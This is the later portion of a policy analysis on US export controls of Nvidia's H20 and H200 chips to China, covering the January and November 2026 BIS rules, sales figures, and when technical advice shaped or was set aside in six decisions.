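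Opponents of the sales also misjudged Beijing. The 20 former officials and experts who wrote to Lutnick, and the think tanks that calculated the effect of a million H20s, assumed China would buy as many as it could get. Lennart Heim of RAND came closest, since he thought Beijing should put Huawei's sales first and use Nvidia's chips only for the remaining demand. Beijing did protect Huawei's market, but in 2025 it left most of the remaining demand for legal Nvidia chips unfilled.

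Given the size of the April orders, opponents were probably right that Chinese companies needed the H20, but they were wrong to treat the companies' needs as a guide to government policy. The episode also couldn't settle Chris Miller's question about whether an Alibaba executive would buy Huawei's chips by choice, because the government was restricting the alternative.

### From the H20 to the H200

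In December 2025, after Beijing had turned down the H20, Trump decided to allow sales of a better chip, the H200. It has the same computing power as the H100, 6.7 times the H20's, and its memory bandwidth of 4.8 TB/s is 20 percent higher than the standard H20's. The H200 was still a generation behind Nvidia's best chips, the Blackwell line. Those remained off limits, including the B30A, a cut-down version that Nvidia wanted to sell and Washington had refused to allow.

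One of the main arguments for selling the H20 was that China could use it to run AI models but could hardly train a leading one with it. That argument does not apply to selling the H200, which is a good training chip. Its TPP of 15,832 is more than three times the October 2023 rule's threshold for the upper class of controlled chips.

The argument for keeping Chinese companies on American technology still applied, and was perhaps stronger, since buyers would give up more by refusing a better chip. Lutnick's aim of staying one step ahead of what China could build also still applied. On paper, the H200 has about a third more computing power than Huawei's 910C and 50% more memory bandwidth. It fits that aim better than the H20, which was far behind the 910C in computing power.

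### The January 2026 rule

The H20 reversal had come without a published rule. For the H200, BIS issued one in January 2026. It kept the license requirement but changed how BIS reviews applications to send certain chips to China. Instead of presuming that it would refuse, BIS would decide case by case if a chip had both

- a TPP below 21,000, and
- a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s (6.5 TB/s).

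Applications for chips above either ceiling still faced a presumption of denial. The ceilings fit chips that were already on the market:

| | TPP | Memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 2,368 | 4.0 TB/s |
| Upper class in the October 2023 rule | 4,800 and up | not counted |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 12,032 | 3.2 TB/s |
| Nvidia H200 | 15,832 | 4.8 TB/s |
| AMD MI325X | about 20,900 | 6.0 TB/s |
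| **Ceiling for case-by-case review** | **21,000** | **6.5 TB/s** |
| Nvidia B300 (Blackwell) | about 54,000 | 8.0 TB/s |

Nvidia designed the H20 to fit under the limits BIS set in 2023. This time BIS seems to have chosen limits to fit existing products. AMD's MI325X is less than 1 percent below the TPP ceiling, which is unlikely to be a coincidence.

In March 2025, the Institute for Progress (IFP) proposed that BIS add memory bandwidth to its thresholds so that chips like the H20 would need a license. The private notice sent to Nvidia that April used bandwidth to require a license, with the H20's own 4.0 TB/s as the reference point. The January 2026 rule instead uses bandwidth to limit which chips BIS may approve for sale. That limit is more than 60 percent above the bandwidth of the H20, which the government had stopped nine months earlier.

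The bandwidth ceiling still does some of what IFP wanted. Without it, Nvidia could have built a more powerful version of the H20, again pairing modest computing power with the fastest memory available, and applied for a license under the easier policy. The ceiling limits such a chip to about a third more bandwidth than the H200. BIS had come to believe that memory mattered, either because analysts convinced it or on its own, but it set the ceiling to fit a decision to allow H200 sales.

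For each product, a company may ship at most half as much computing power to China as it ships to customers in the United States. Since each unit of a product has the same TPP, the company can ship at most one chip to China for every two it ships to US customers. Applicants also have to certify that American customers have enough supply and that making chips for China will not take factory capacity from American customers. These conditions respond to the complaint in the July 2025 letter that more chips for China meant fewer for the United States.

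The limit also partly meets Heim's request to restrict quantity, but it applies to each product separately and doesn't count the Nvidia and Huawei chips that China already has. Representative John Moolenaar had wanted to hold China's total AI computing power to 10 percent of the American level. Capping China's purchases of the aging H200 at half of US sales could turn out stricter or looser than that, depending on how many H200s Americans bought.

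The security conditions require the buyer to have procedures that keep unauthorized users from reaching the chips remotely, and the exporter to certify that the chips are not for military use. This addresses Heim's point that China's military could use a commercial data center without owning a chip, but it relies on Chinese companies to check their own customers.

**Testing and the tariff.** An independent laboratory in the United States has to confirm each product's specifications before it goes to China. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so Nvidia has to bring the chips into the United States for testing, and the government charges a 25 percent tariff when they arrive. Testing can catch a shipment that does not match its license. But the H200 was a standard product with well-known specifications, and a laboratory in Taiwan could have tested it just as well, so routing the chips through the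 United States mainly served to collect the tariff.

Unlike the tariff, which is a published tax on imports, the 15 percent share of H20 revenue was a charge on exports, and Fortune reported that the government had published no regulation for it.

Nvidia said it could not pass any of the tariff on to its customers. Suppose it sells an H200 for $100 and customs values the chip at that price. If production costs are $25, roughly Nvidia's average per $100 of sales, and the tariff is another $25, Nvidia keeps $50. It would keep about $75 from a $100 sale elsewhere. The real tariff may be lower, because the customs value can be less than the selling price, but the example shows why Nvidia would rather use scarce factory capacity for other products.

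### From license to delivery

A US license was still not enough to get Nvidia's H200 chips into China. Nvidia received its first H200 license in February 2026, for what it called small amounts and specific customers. By late that month, it had earned nothing from the program and did not know whether China would let any of the chips in. It later took a charge of $0.4 billion for H200 inventory and supplies it no longer expected to use. The H20 charge had been $4.5 billion, so the company had risked much less on Chinese approval the second time.

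By July the Commerce Department had approved about ten Chinese companies as buyers, including Tencent and ByteDance. But Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee on July 14 that "very few shipments" had taken place and called the quantity "trivial" (Quaggin (2026), in *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). Nvidia's accounts are consistent with this. In the quarter ending July 26, Hopper shipments to China made up less than 1 percent of its data-center revenue, or less than $890 million.

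Kessler presented the trivial number of chips to Congress as reassurance, which is hard to reconcile with the administration's own argument that American chips keep Chinese developers dependent. By that argument, selling so few is a failure. The small number is reassuring only if the sales are a risk.

The first sizable deliveries came that summer. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026), a Reuters story of August 19, reported that ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 H200s in recent weeks and that a few other companies might soon get similar shipments. Those 20,000 chips have the computing power of about 134,000 H20s but the memory bandwidth of only 24,000.

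The Chinese government controlled imports by approving them one case at a time, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026). Each company's American license was understood to cover up to 100,000 chips, but most of them had to stay outside the mainland. According to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*, that meant keeping them in Hong Kong, which does not have enough power to run them. An H200 can draw 700 watts, so 100,000 of them can draw 70 megawatts, not counting cooling and other equipment.

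Hong Kong counts as China under US export rules, so Washington would consider chips there to have already reached China. Beijing would consider them still outside the mainland market, where they would compete with Huawei's chips if they entered.

The reported allowance also raises doubts about Nvidia's description of the licensed amounts as small. Ten companies allowed 100,000 chips each could together buy a million H200s, with five times the total computing power of the 1.33 million H20s that IFP estimated China had ordered in early 2025. The 100,000 figure may be a maximum that only a few companies received, and BIS has not published the licenses. If the figure is roughly right, the limit on H200 sales in 2026 came almost entirely from China.

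### One good quarter

Nvidia's sales to China rose sharply after the first deliveries. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026), a Bloomberg story, reports that Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in the quarter that ended on October 25, 2026. That was 40 times its revenue from licensed H20 sales, but only 2.2 percent of its $107.6 billion in data-center revenue. If customs valued the chips at their selling price, the tariff on them would be about $600 million, compared with at most $9 million for the 15 percent share of licensed H20 sales.

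Nvidia did not give the number of chips. At an assumed price of $30,000 each, $2.4 billion would buy 80,000 H200s. This roughly fits the other reports, since eight companies receiving 10,000 each would also total 80,000. The number would be 120,000 at $20,000 each and 60,000 at $40,000.

On November 17, Kress, by then interim chief executive, told analysts that Nvidia was no longer shipping Hopper data-center chips to China. The company expected revenue of $130 billion in the following quarter and assumed none of it would come from data-center computing products sold in China (secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026)).

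Kress's statement that shipments had stopped is stronger evidence than the forecast, which would prove little on its own. In August 2026 Nvidia had also assumed no such revenue from China for the next quarter, but then sold $2.4 billion worth. It had made the same assumption in November 2025. There was no public sign by early December that shipments had resumed.

Nvidia's reason for stopping is less clear. Its licenses had apparently not run out, since in August it had shipped only a fraction of what they allowed. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) reports that on the same day the company announced a board committee to oversee national security policy, export controls and trade risk. Jensen Huang had resigned as chief executive the week before, and BIS had issued its rule on remote access to advanced chips the day before. Harvey Jones, the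 new chair of the board, said that "national security dynamics are making major changes in our marketplace".

Politics is therefore the most likely reason, but the business case had weakened too. Nvidia was paying a 25 percent tariff on an old product, needed approval from two governments for each sale, and had more demand for its newer chips than it could easily meet. It could avoid further trouble in Washington by giving up only 2 percent of its data-center revenue. This time Nvidia itself ended the sales, whereas Washington had ended them in April 2025 and Beijing had restricted them from that summer on.

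### Which predictions did the outcome test?

If H20s sold for $12,000 each, as IFP assumed, only about 5,000 reached China under the licenses. Nvidia made an estimated one million H20s in 2024, and at the same price, its $4.6 billion of sales in early 2025 would add about 380,000 more. The licensed sales therefore increased China's supply of H20s by about 0.4 percent. Any help the chip gave China's military or AI companies came almost entirely from units Nvidia sold before it needed a license.

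The outcome therefore doesn't show whether another million H20s would have done the damage that opponents predicted. The harm did not occur, but supporters of the July decision can't take credit for that, because Beijing prevented it. Opponents can't claim that events proved them right either, since they had warned about large sales.

The same is true of most of the promised benefits. Chinese developers could not buy the chip, so they could not become more dependent on it. Most of the expected revenue did not arrive either. Nvidia's licensed H20 and H200 sales to China came to less than $3.4 billion from August 2025 to October 2026, although Huang had valued the Chinese market at $50 billion a year.

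The period after sales were allowed again still partly tested some of the arguments, because it was much like a continued ban. Huang had predicted that without American competition, Chinese companies would build their own platform. Nvidia now says that its exclusion helped competitors gain developers and customers. DeepSeek's use of Huawei's chips and Huawei's rising output give some support to this view.

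But memory and manufacturing capacity limit Huawei's output, and the company would probably have sold everything it made whether or not Nvidia could sell the H20. The effect on software is more plausible, since companies that can't get Nvidia's chips have to learn to use Huawei's. No public data separates that effect from Beijing's own push for domestic chips, which began long before the H20 dispute.

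The H200 deliveries are limited evidence about demand. After a year with almost no legal supply, Chinese companies bought $2.4 billion worth of Nvidia's chips in one quarter when both governments allowed it. They still wanted American chips, despite any move to Huawei. That may be because Nvidia's technology has a lasting hold on its customers, or because chips were scarce and companies bought whatever they could get.

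The outcome counts more strongly against Anton Leicht's reconstruction of the strategic case, in which denying China the H20 might look like an attack on the Chinese economy and provoke a drastic response. Beijing itself restricted the chip a few weeks after getting access back, which it would hardly have done if it feared for its economy without it. It evidently thought it could do without the H20, though it may still resent American controls in principle and may feel differently about giving up chips by choice than about losing them to a foreign decision.

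The largest addition to China's computing power from legal sales in this period came from the H200, which had hardly come up in the debates of mid-2025. If Nvidia sold 80,000 H200s, together they have about 40 percent of the computing power of all the H20s ordered in early 2025, but only 7 percent of the memory bandwidth. Opponents had warned mainly about the H20's usefulness for inference, but China instead received a smaller number of chips that are much better than the H20 for training.

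## When does technical analysis decide such cases, and when is it set aside?

The US government stopped H20 sales in April 2025 and allowed them again in July, although the chip had not changed, so technical analysis alone can't explain both decisions. Four other decisions about AI hardware for China help show when such analysis influences policy: the December 2024 ban on selling high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the refusal to allow Nvidia's B30A in late 2025, the approval of the H200 soon afterwards, and the November 2026 rule on remote access to advanced chips.

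Most of the technical advice in these cases was to restrict. Government staff recommended limits on the H20, and IFP wanted tighter controls. A decision to restrict can therefore match the advice without resulting from it.

### The B30A

In November 2025 the Trump administration decided not to let Nvidia sell the B30A, its cut-down Blackwell chip, in China. According to IFP, President Trump denied China the chip in trade negotiations. He said publicly that the United States would not let anyone else have the most advanced AI chips.

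IFP had estimated how B30A exports would affect the computing power that the United States and China would each gain from AI chips made in 2026. With no exports and no smuggling, the United States would gain 21 to 49 times as much as China, depending on whether one counts Blackwell chips at their 4-bit or 8-bit speed. B30A exports would cut that ratio to 4 in a conservative scenario. In an aggressive scenario, China would gain 1.1 times as much as the United States.

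In early December IFP published a similar calculation for the H200, in which unlimited sales would leave the US gain at 1.2 to 6.7 times China's. IFP also estimated that Chinese developers could match an American training cluster at about 20 percent more cost with B30As and about 50 percent more with H200s. The H200 was therefore the less damaging chip to sell. But the ranges for the two chips overlap, and much of the spread within each comes from how many chips China would buy, so on this analysis the number of chips mattered at least as much as the choice of model.

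Trump refused one chip and allowed the other within weeks, which fits a simple rule about generations (sell Hopper, keep Blackwell) better than it fits IFP's estimates. Such a rule is practical because an official can apply it by reading a product name and a president can explain it in a sentence. IFP's analysis may have helped persuade people around Trump that Blackwell chips were the ones to protect, but his stated reason did not depend on its calculations.

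In January 2026, a BIS rule made part of this preference a numerical limit. A cut-down Blackwell can get the easier case-by-case review only if its total processing performance (TPP) is less than about 39 percent of the full B300's.

### The rule on remote access

BIS said in 2009, and again in 2014, that providing computing power through the cloud was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. A Chinese company that could not buy an advanced chip could therefore legally rent one in another country. By early 2026, the House had passed a bill to close this gap by extending export controls to cloud services.

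*A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026) describes the discussions of a working group at the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank. The group's members generally thought that limits on Chinese use of overseas data centers were "quite doable", because the government could attach conditions to the export of the chips.

The November 2026 rule requires exporters to get a license if they know that the chips will go into a data center that provides more than 12 million TPP to companies headquartered in China or another country under a US arms embargo. It does not directly regulate renting computing power. Morrison Foerster adds that linked data centers count together, and that centers already over the limit have 90 days to get a license. The rule also requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception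 for many transactions with American companies.

The limit of 12 million TPP equals about 758 H200s or 222 B300s. DeepSeek's cluster for training V3 had 2.7 times that TPP, so the limit is low enough to catch a serious training cluster. It is less certain to catch inference, because separate copies of a finished model don't need to exchange results. A provider could in principle serve Chinese customers from several unlinked data centers that each stay just under the limit.

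Tang and Tran had described a related weakness in February. If a user can split a job across about ten clusters, the threshold may have to be about a tenth the size of the jobs the government wants to catch. Lower thresholds would bring more ordinary users under surveillance, which worried some members of the group.

The limit also does not account for memory. It adds up TPP and covers only chips on the 3A090 list, so a chip like the H20, which falls just short of that list, would not count. The January 2026 rule included memory bandwidth, but this one went back to measuring only computing power, as BIS did in 2023.

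### Who wrote it?

BIS, the agency in charge of export controls, said in its press release that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. The statement does not show whether BIS's engineers chose or checked the 12 million threshold. Shortly before the release, The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* reported that Commerce was completing the rule, which could help it answer its critics. Both accounts can be true if the Treasury and the council wrote the text and BIS prepared it for publication.

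The wording probably reflects a dispute between departments. Citing six unnamed sources, *Lutnick stalled curbing Nvidia chip sales to China* (Caputo and Curi, 2026) reported that Trump approved action in May, in August and on November 5, 2026, against companies suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China, and that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick stalled each time. In the Oval Office on November 5, Lutnick reportedly warned that the restrictions would "start a trade war with China". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and several other senior officials wanted to go ahead.

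A Commerce spokesperson denied that Bessent had confronted Lutnick and would not immediately comment on the rest. But Trump partly confirmed the dispute the day the rule was released. According to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026), he acknowledged tension between the two departments, suggested that Lutnick may have delayed restrictions to protect relations with China, and said he understood "both sides of it".

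The delayed measures were narrower than the remote-access rule because they concerned particular companies, mainly Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. The dispute also shows that a department's position is hard to predict from its name. Bessent had defended giving up the H20 control in 2025, while Lutnick had called for stronger curbs before he took office.

### The six decisions side by side

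| Decision | What analysts advised | Who decided | Legal instrument | Competing interests | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HBM ban, December 2024 | CSIS later criticized the long warning, and IFP wanted HBM inside finished chips covered too | Biden administration | Published BIS rule | Memory makers' sales | China stockpiled first, but memory later limited Huawei |
| H20 letter, April 2025 | Government staff and IFP wanted a restriction | Not public | Private letter from BIS | Nvidia's orders, the trade war | Sales stopped until August |
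| H20 reversal, July 2025 | Heim and others opposed large sales, while Leicht set out a case for them | Trump, by most accounts | Licenses, with no new rule | Rare earths, Nvidia's sales | About 5,000 chips sold before Beijing blocked the rest |
| B30A refusal, November 2025 | IFP opposed sales | Trump | Existing controls | Nvidia's sales, trade talks | No licensed sales |
| H200 approval, December 2025 | IFP warned against large sales | Trump | Published BIS rule, January 2026 | Nvidia's sales, tariff revenue, the trade truce | $2.4 billion of sales in one quarter, then none |
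| Remote access, November 2026 | Tang and Tran's group thought limits feasible but easy to evade | Treasury and National Security Council | Published BIS rule | Data center operators, Nvidia, the trade truce | In force since November 19, too recent to judge |

The government tightened export controls in four cases and loosened them in two. Trump made both decisions to loosen them during a trade truce between the United States and China, and both helped Nvidia. But he refused to allow exports of the B30A under much the same conditions.

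### Published rules and private letters

The government gave up the H20 restriction, which rested on a private letter, after three months, but it has kept the HBM ban, which is a published rule. This suggests that advice lasts longer once it is written into a public rule.

The history of the AI Diffusion Rule weakens this conclusion, because publishing that rule did not stop officials who disagreed with it from setting it aside. BIS published the rule, a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips, in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. In May the new administration announced that it would not enforce it. Morrison Foerster notes that BIS formally rescinded most of it only in November 2026, so for 18 months the rule was formally in place but had little effect.

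Published rules can loosen controls as well as tighten them. The H200 approval, for example, also became a published rule with detailed conditions. Either way, the government has to state its terms, so analysts can check them and Congress can object to them.

### Did the analysis answer the right question?

In July 2025 the public technical debate was about how well the H20 runs models and how many chips Huawei can make. Officials who needed rare earths had to choose which concession would harm the United States least. Most analysis of the H20 did not compare it with design software, aircraft parts or anything else Washington could have offered, so better measurements of the chip would not have helped them much.

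Trump seems to have asked whether the B30A was among the most advanced chips. That question is easy to answer, and the answer happened to support the analysts' position.

The H200 decision does not fit this explanation well. IFP's report of December 7, 2025 addressed the decision directly and calculated the effects of selling different quantities. Officials were about to meet on the subject, but soon after publication the news site Semafor reported that Commerce would allow the exports. The report may have come too late to affect the decision.

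BIS's supply conditions did address IFP's warning that chips for China would compete with American orders for the same factory capacity. The former officials who wrote to Lutnick in July had raised the same problem, so IFP may not have been the source of these conditions. Still, the conditions suggest that an analysis can affect the terms of a chip sale even when it fails to prevent the sale.

### Trade talks and Nvidia's interests

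Trade negotiations do not rule out restrictions. Trump refused to allow exports of the B30A during one, and his administration released the remote-access rule on the day he left for Asia, where he expected to meet Xi Jinping for the third time that year. In April 2025, before the truce, the trade war may even have made it easier to restrict the H20.

The effect seems to depend on what a restriction would change. Refusing to allow exports of the B30A left existing controls unchanged, so China lost nothing it already had. Lutnick's reported warning concerned new restrictions, which Beijing could treat as a breach of the truce. The H20 control was a convenient concession because it was recent, had no published rule behind it and covered a chip China had been buying freely.

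Nvidia had a lot of money at stake in most of these decisions. It lost on the H20 in April and on the B30A, but won on the H20 in July and on the H200, so its financial interest alone does not explain the results. Caputo and Curi wrote that Huang had largely convinced Trump and Lutnick that selling weaker chips to China was good for national security.

According to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From Jensen Huang's Transcribed Interview* (2026), Huang told members on December 1 that he was not familiar with military uses of Nvidia's technology and would defer to the government. This is a summary by the committee's Republican majority, which has been critical of him, not a transcript. If it is accurate, Nvidia could tell officials a great deal about software and markets, but the government's own specialists had to judge the military risk.

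### Congress and the scandal

The restrictions of April 2025 and November 2026 came months after members of Congress pressed for them. Nvidia received notice about two months after the letters on the H20, and the remote-access rule came at least nine months after the House passed its bill. When members objected to the July reversal, the government issued the licenses anyway.

This makes sense because a letter from members of Congress, unlike a law, isn't binding. ABC News lists Senate proposals that would let Congress review licenses to export advanced chips to China and require the Commerce Department to track where chips go.

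A scandal at Nvidia came just before the remote-access rule. PBS News' *What we know after Jensen Huang's resignation as Nvidia's CEO* (2026) reports that Huang resigned on November 12, 2026, after admitting a relationship with a former Megaspeed executive. US officials suspect her of ties to Chinese intelligence and suspect Megaspeed of diverting Nvidia chips to China, but neither suspicion has been established. The Justice Department is criminally investigating Megaspeed and said in November that it had reached no conclusion about the executive. Associated Press' *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang wraps marathon 12-hour interview, but leaves lawmakers frustrated* (2026) reports that Huang told House members Nvidia had complied with export law and had not knowingly diverted chips.

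Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, called the rule the first policy response to the scandal. That is right about the timing but not the origin. The Information's *Trump Administration Working on AI Rule to Curb China’s Remote Access* shows that a small group was already working on such a rule by late August, and nobody could have written one this complicated in the four days after the resignation. The scandal probably made it harder to keep delaying a text that was nearly ready.

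The political pressure on Nvidia did not last long. The board reinstated Huang on November 23, the day after Trump publicly called for it. *Nvidia board reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO* (Huamani and Madhani, 2026) quotes Trump as saying that the board "decided to do what we wanted them to do". By then the rule had been in force for four days. If the drafters had started only when the scandal broke, they might have missed the chance to act while the pressure lasted.

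### Pressure on BIS staff

The clearest report of interference with specialists concerns the H200. On November 19, 2026, The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cited three people with knowledge of the matter who said that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, had pressed staff in recent months to speed up approvals. Two of them said he sometimes told staff to approve exports over other departments' objections, according to *Nvidia H200 sales to China were fast-tracked by a top US official* (Stanciuc, 2026).

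The sources are anonymous, and the head of an agency with a large backlog may have ordinary reasons to hurry his staff. Approving a sale over another department's objection is more serious, because other departments can spot risks that BIS might miss.

BIS licensed more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for China between December 2025 and May 2026, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). The House Foreign Affairs Committee released the government records, which mark the chips as approved but not shipped. If all the chips were H200s, they would have 4.4 times the computing power of the H20s that Chinese companies ordered in early 2025.

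BIS had therefore already approved hundreds of thousands of chips when Kessler assured a House committee in July 2026 that few had shipped. A member of Congress who heard only the shipment figure could have concluded that BIS was being cautious.

### Overridden or outweighed?

Supporters of the administration can read this history more favorably, as one in which Trump and his advisers heard the technical case and decided that something else mattered more. They can point out that Congress told BIS to serve foreign policy and economic aims as well as security, and that voters elected the president to choose between them. A rare earth shortage that stops factories is also a harm, and chip specialists have no special authority to decide how many H20 sales to allow to avoid it.

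The 20 percent figure for the H20 and the low estimate of Huawei's output also gave officials some reason to doubt technical claims. In December 2025 IFP expected Chinese companies to want large numbers of H200s and pointed out that China had not restricted the chip, but Beijing then kept most of the approved chips out of the mainland.

But this defense depends on whether officials weighed the advice at all. Advice is outweighed when the person deciding has it, accepts its facts and gives more weight to another aim. It is overridden when the decision comes first and the specialists have to fit their work to it, or when nobody asks them. The outcome can be the same in both cases, so only the records of the decision can tell them apart. Useful evidence would include:

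- an assessment by BIS or another agency, dated before the decision
- a statement of what the government expected to gain and what risk it accepted in return
- a description of the chip that stays the same when the policy changes
- a record of other departments' objections, and of whether they could appeal to a higher committee

Judged on the public evidence, the July reversal does badly on all four points. A classified assessment could still show that officials weighed the risk and accepted it.

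The H200 decision looks more like a case of outweighed advice, at least at first. Officials planned a high-level meeting before it, and BIS then published conditions that responded to known risks. The reported pressure on staff came later, when BIS was applying those conditions to individual sales. Whether Kessler overrode the objecting departments at that stage depends on whether they could appeal, and lost, or he blocked their appeals. If he blocked them, the published conditions gave less protection than they seemed to.

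Caputo and Curi describe the strangest case. If their sources are right, the president accepted the argument for restrictions three times, and the department responsible did not carry out his decision. Elected officials' right to choose the aim can't justify the department's inaction, because the president had already chosen.

### Why six cases prove little

These six decisions can suggest explanations but can't prove one. They are not independent, since the same president was in office for five, Nvidia was involved in most, and each decision affected the next. For example, Trump offered the H200 after Beijing had turned down the H20. The six are also famous cases. BIS handles many thousands of license applications, and technical advice may routinely decide those that don't get cabinet-level attention.

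Six cases are also too few to distinguish among the many possible explanations. Six conditions that can each be present or absent give 64 combinations, and six cases cover at most six. Anyone who adds another condition, such as the president's mood or the state of the stock market, can probably make it fit the cases.

### What advisers can do

Export control decisions need hardware analysts to measure the chip and policy staff to choose the government's aims, because neither group can do the other's work. Several of the failures in the H20 dispute happened because the two groups did not combine their work.

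Anyone who gives a speed should also name the workload. The 20 percent figure for the H20 misled people because it was given without one. It would have been more useful to say that the H20 is up to 19 percent faster than the H100 for a single user and about a third as fast in a large service. Policy staff could then ask which of these situations is closer to the use they are worried about.

Quantities need as much care as specifications. Lennart Heim compared Huawei's output with H20 sales. The higher estimate of Huawei's output overturned his comparison for computing power but not for memory bandwidth, so analysts should give totals for both. Unlike outsiders, policy staff see the license applications. The records of 879,000 approved chips became public about six months after the period they cover. Even a rough total, published earlier, would have let analysts estimate the effect before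 BIS approved more chips.

The conclusion should also state the policy's aim. Tang and Tran noted after the H200 decision that the government had still not settled whether it wanted to cap China's capabilities, slow their growth or shape the conditions in which they develop. Analysts can give advice for each possible aim without waiting for the government to choose. For the H20, they could have advised that moderate sales were tolerable if the aim was to limit training, but only small sales if it was to limit inference. An official who then changed the policy would have had to say that the aim had changed, and could less easily have claimed that the chip was harmless.

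Finally, analysts and policy staff should draft a rule before anyone asks for it. IFP wanted a public rule to follow the April 2025 letter, but none did, and the restriction was easy to drop. The group working on remote access had a draft ready when the political opportunity came. Drafting early also gives engineers time to test the rule on real products. Such a test would show that a limit based only on TPP misses chips like the H20. BIS is accepting comments on the remote-access rule until January 19, 2027, so analysts can still propose a limit on memory bandwidth.
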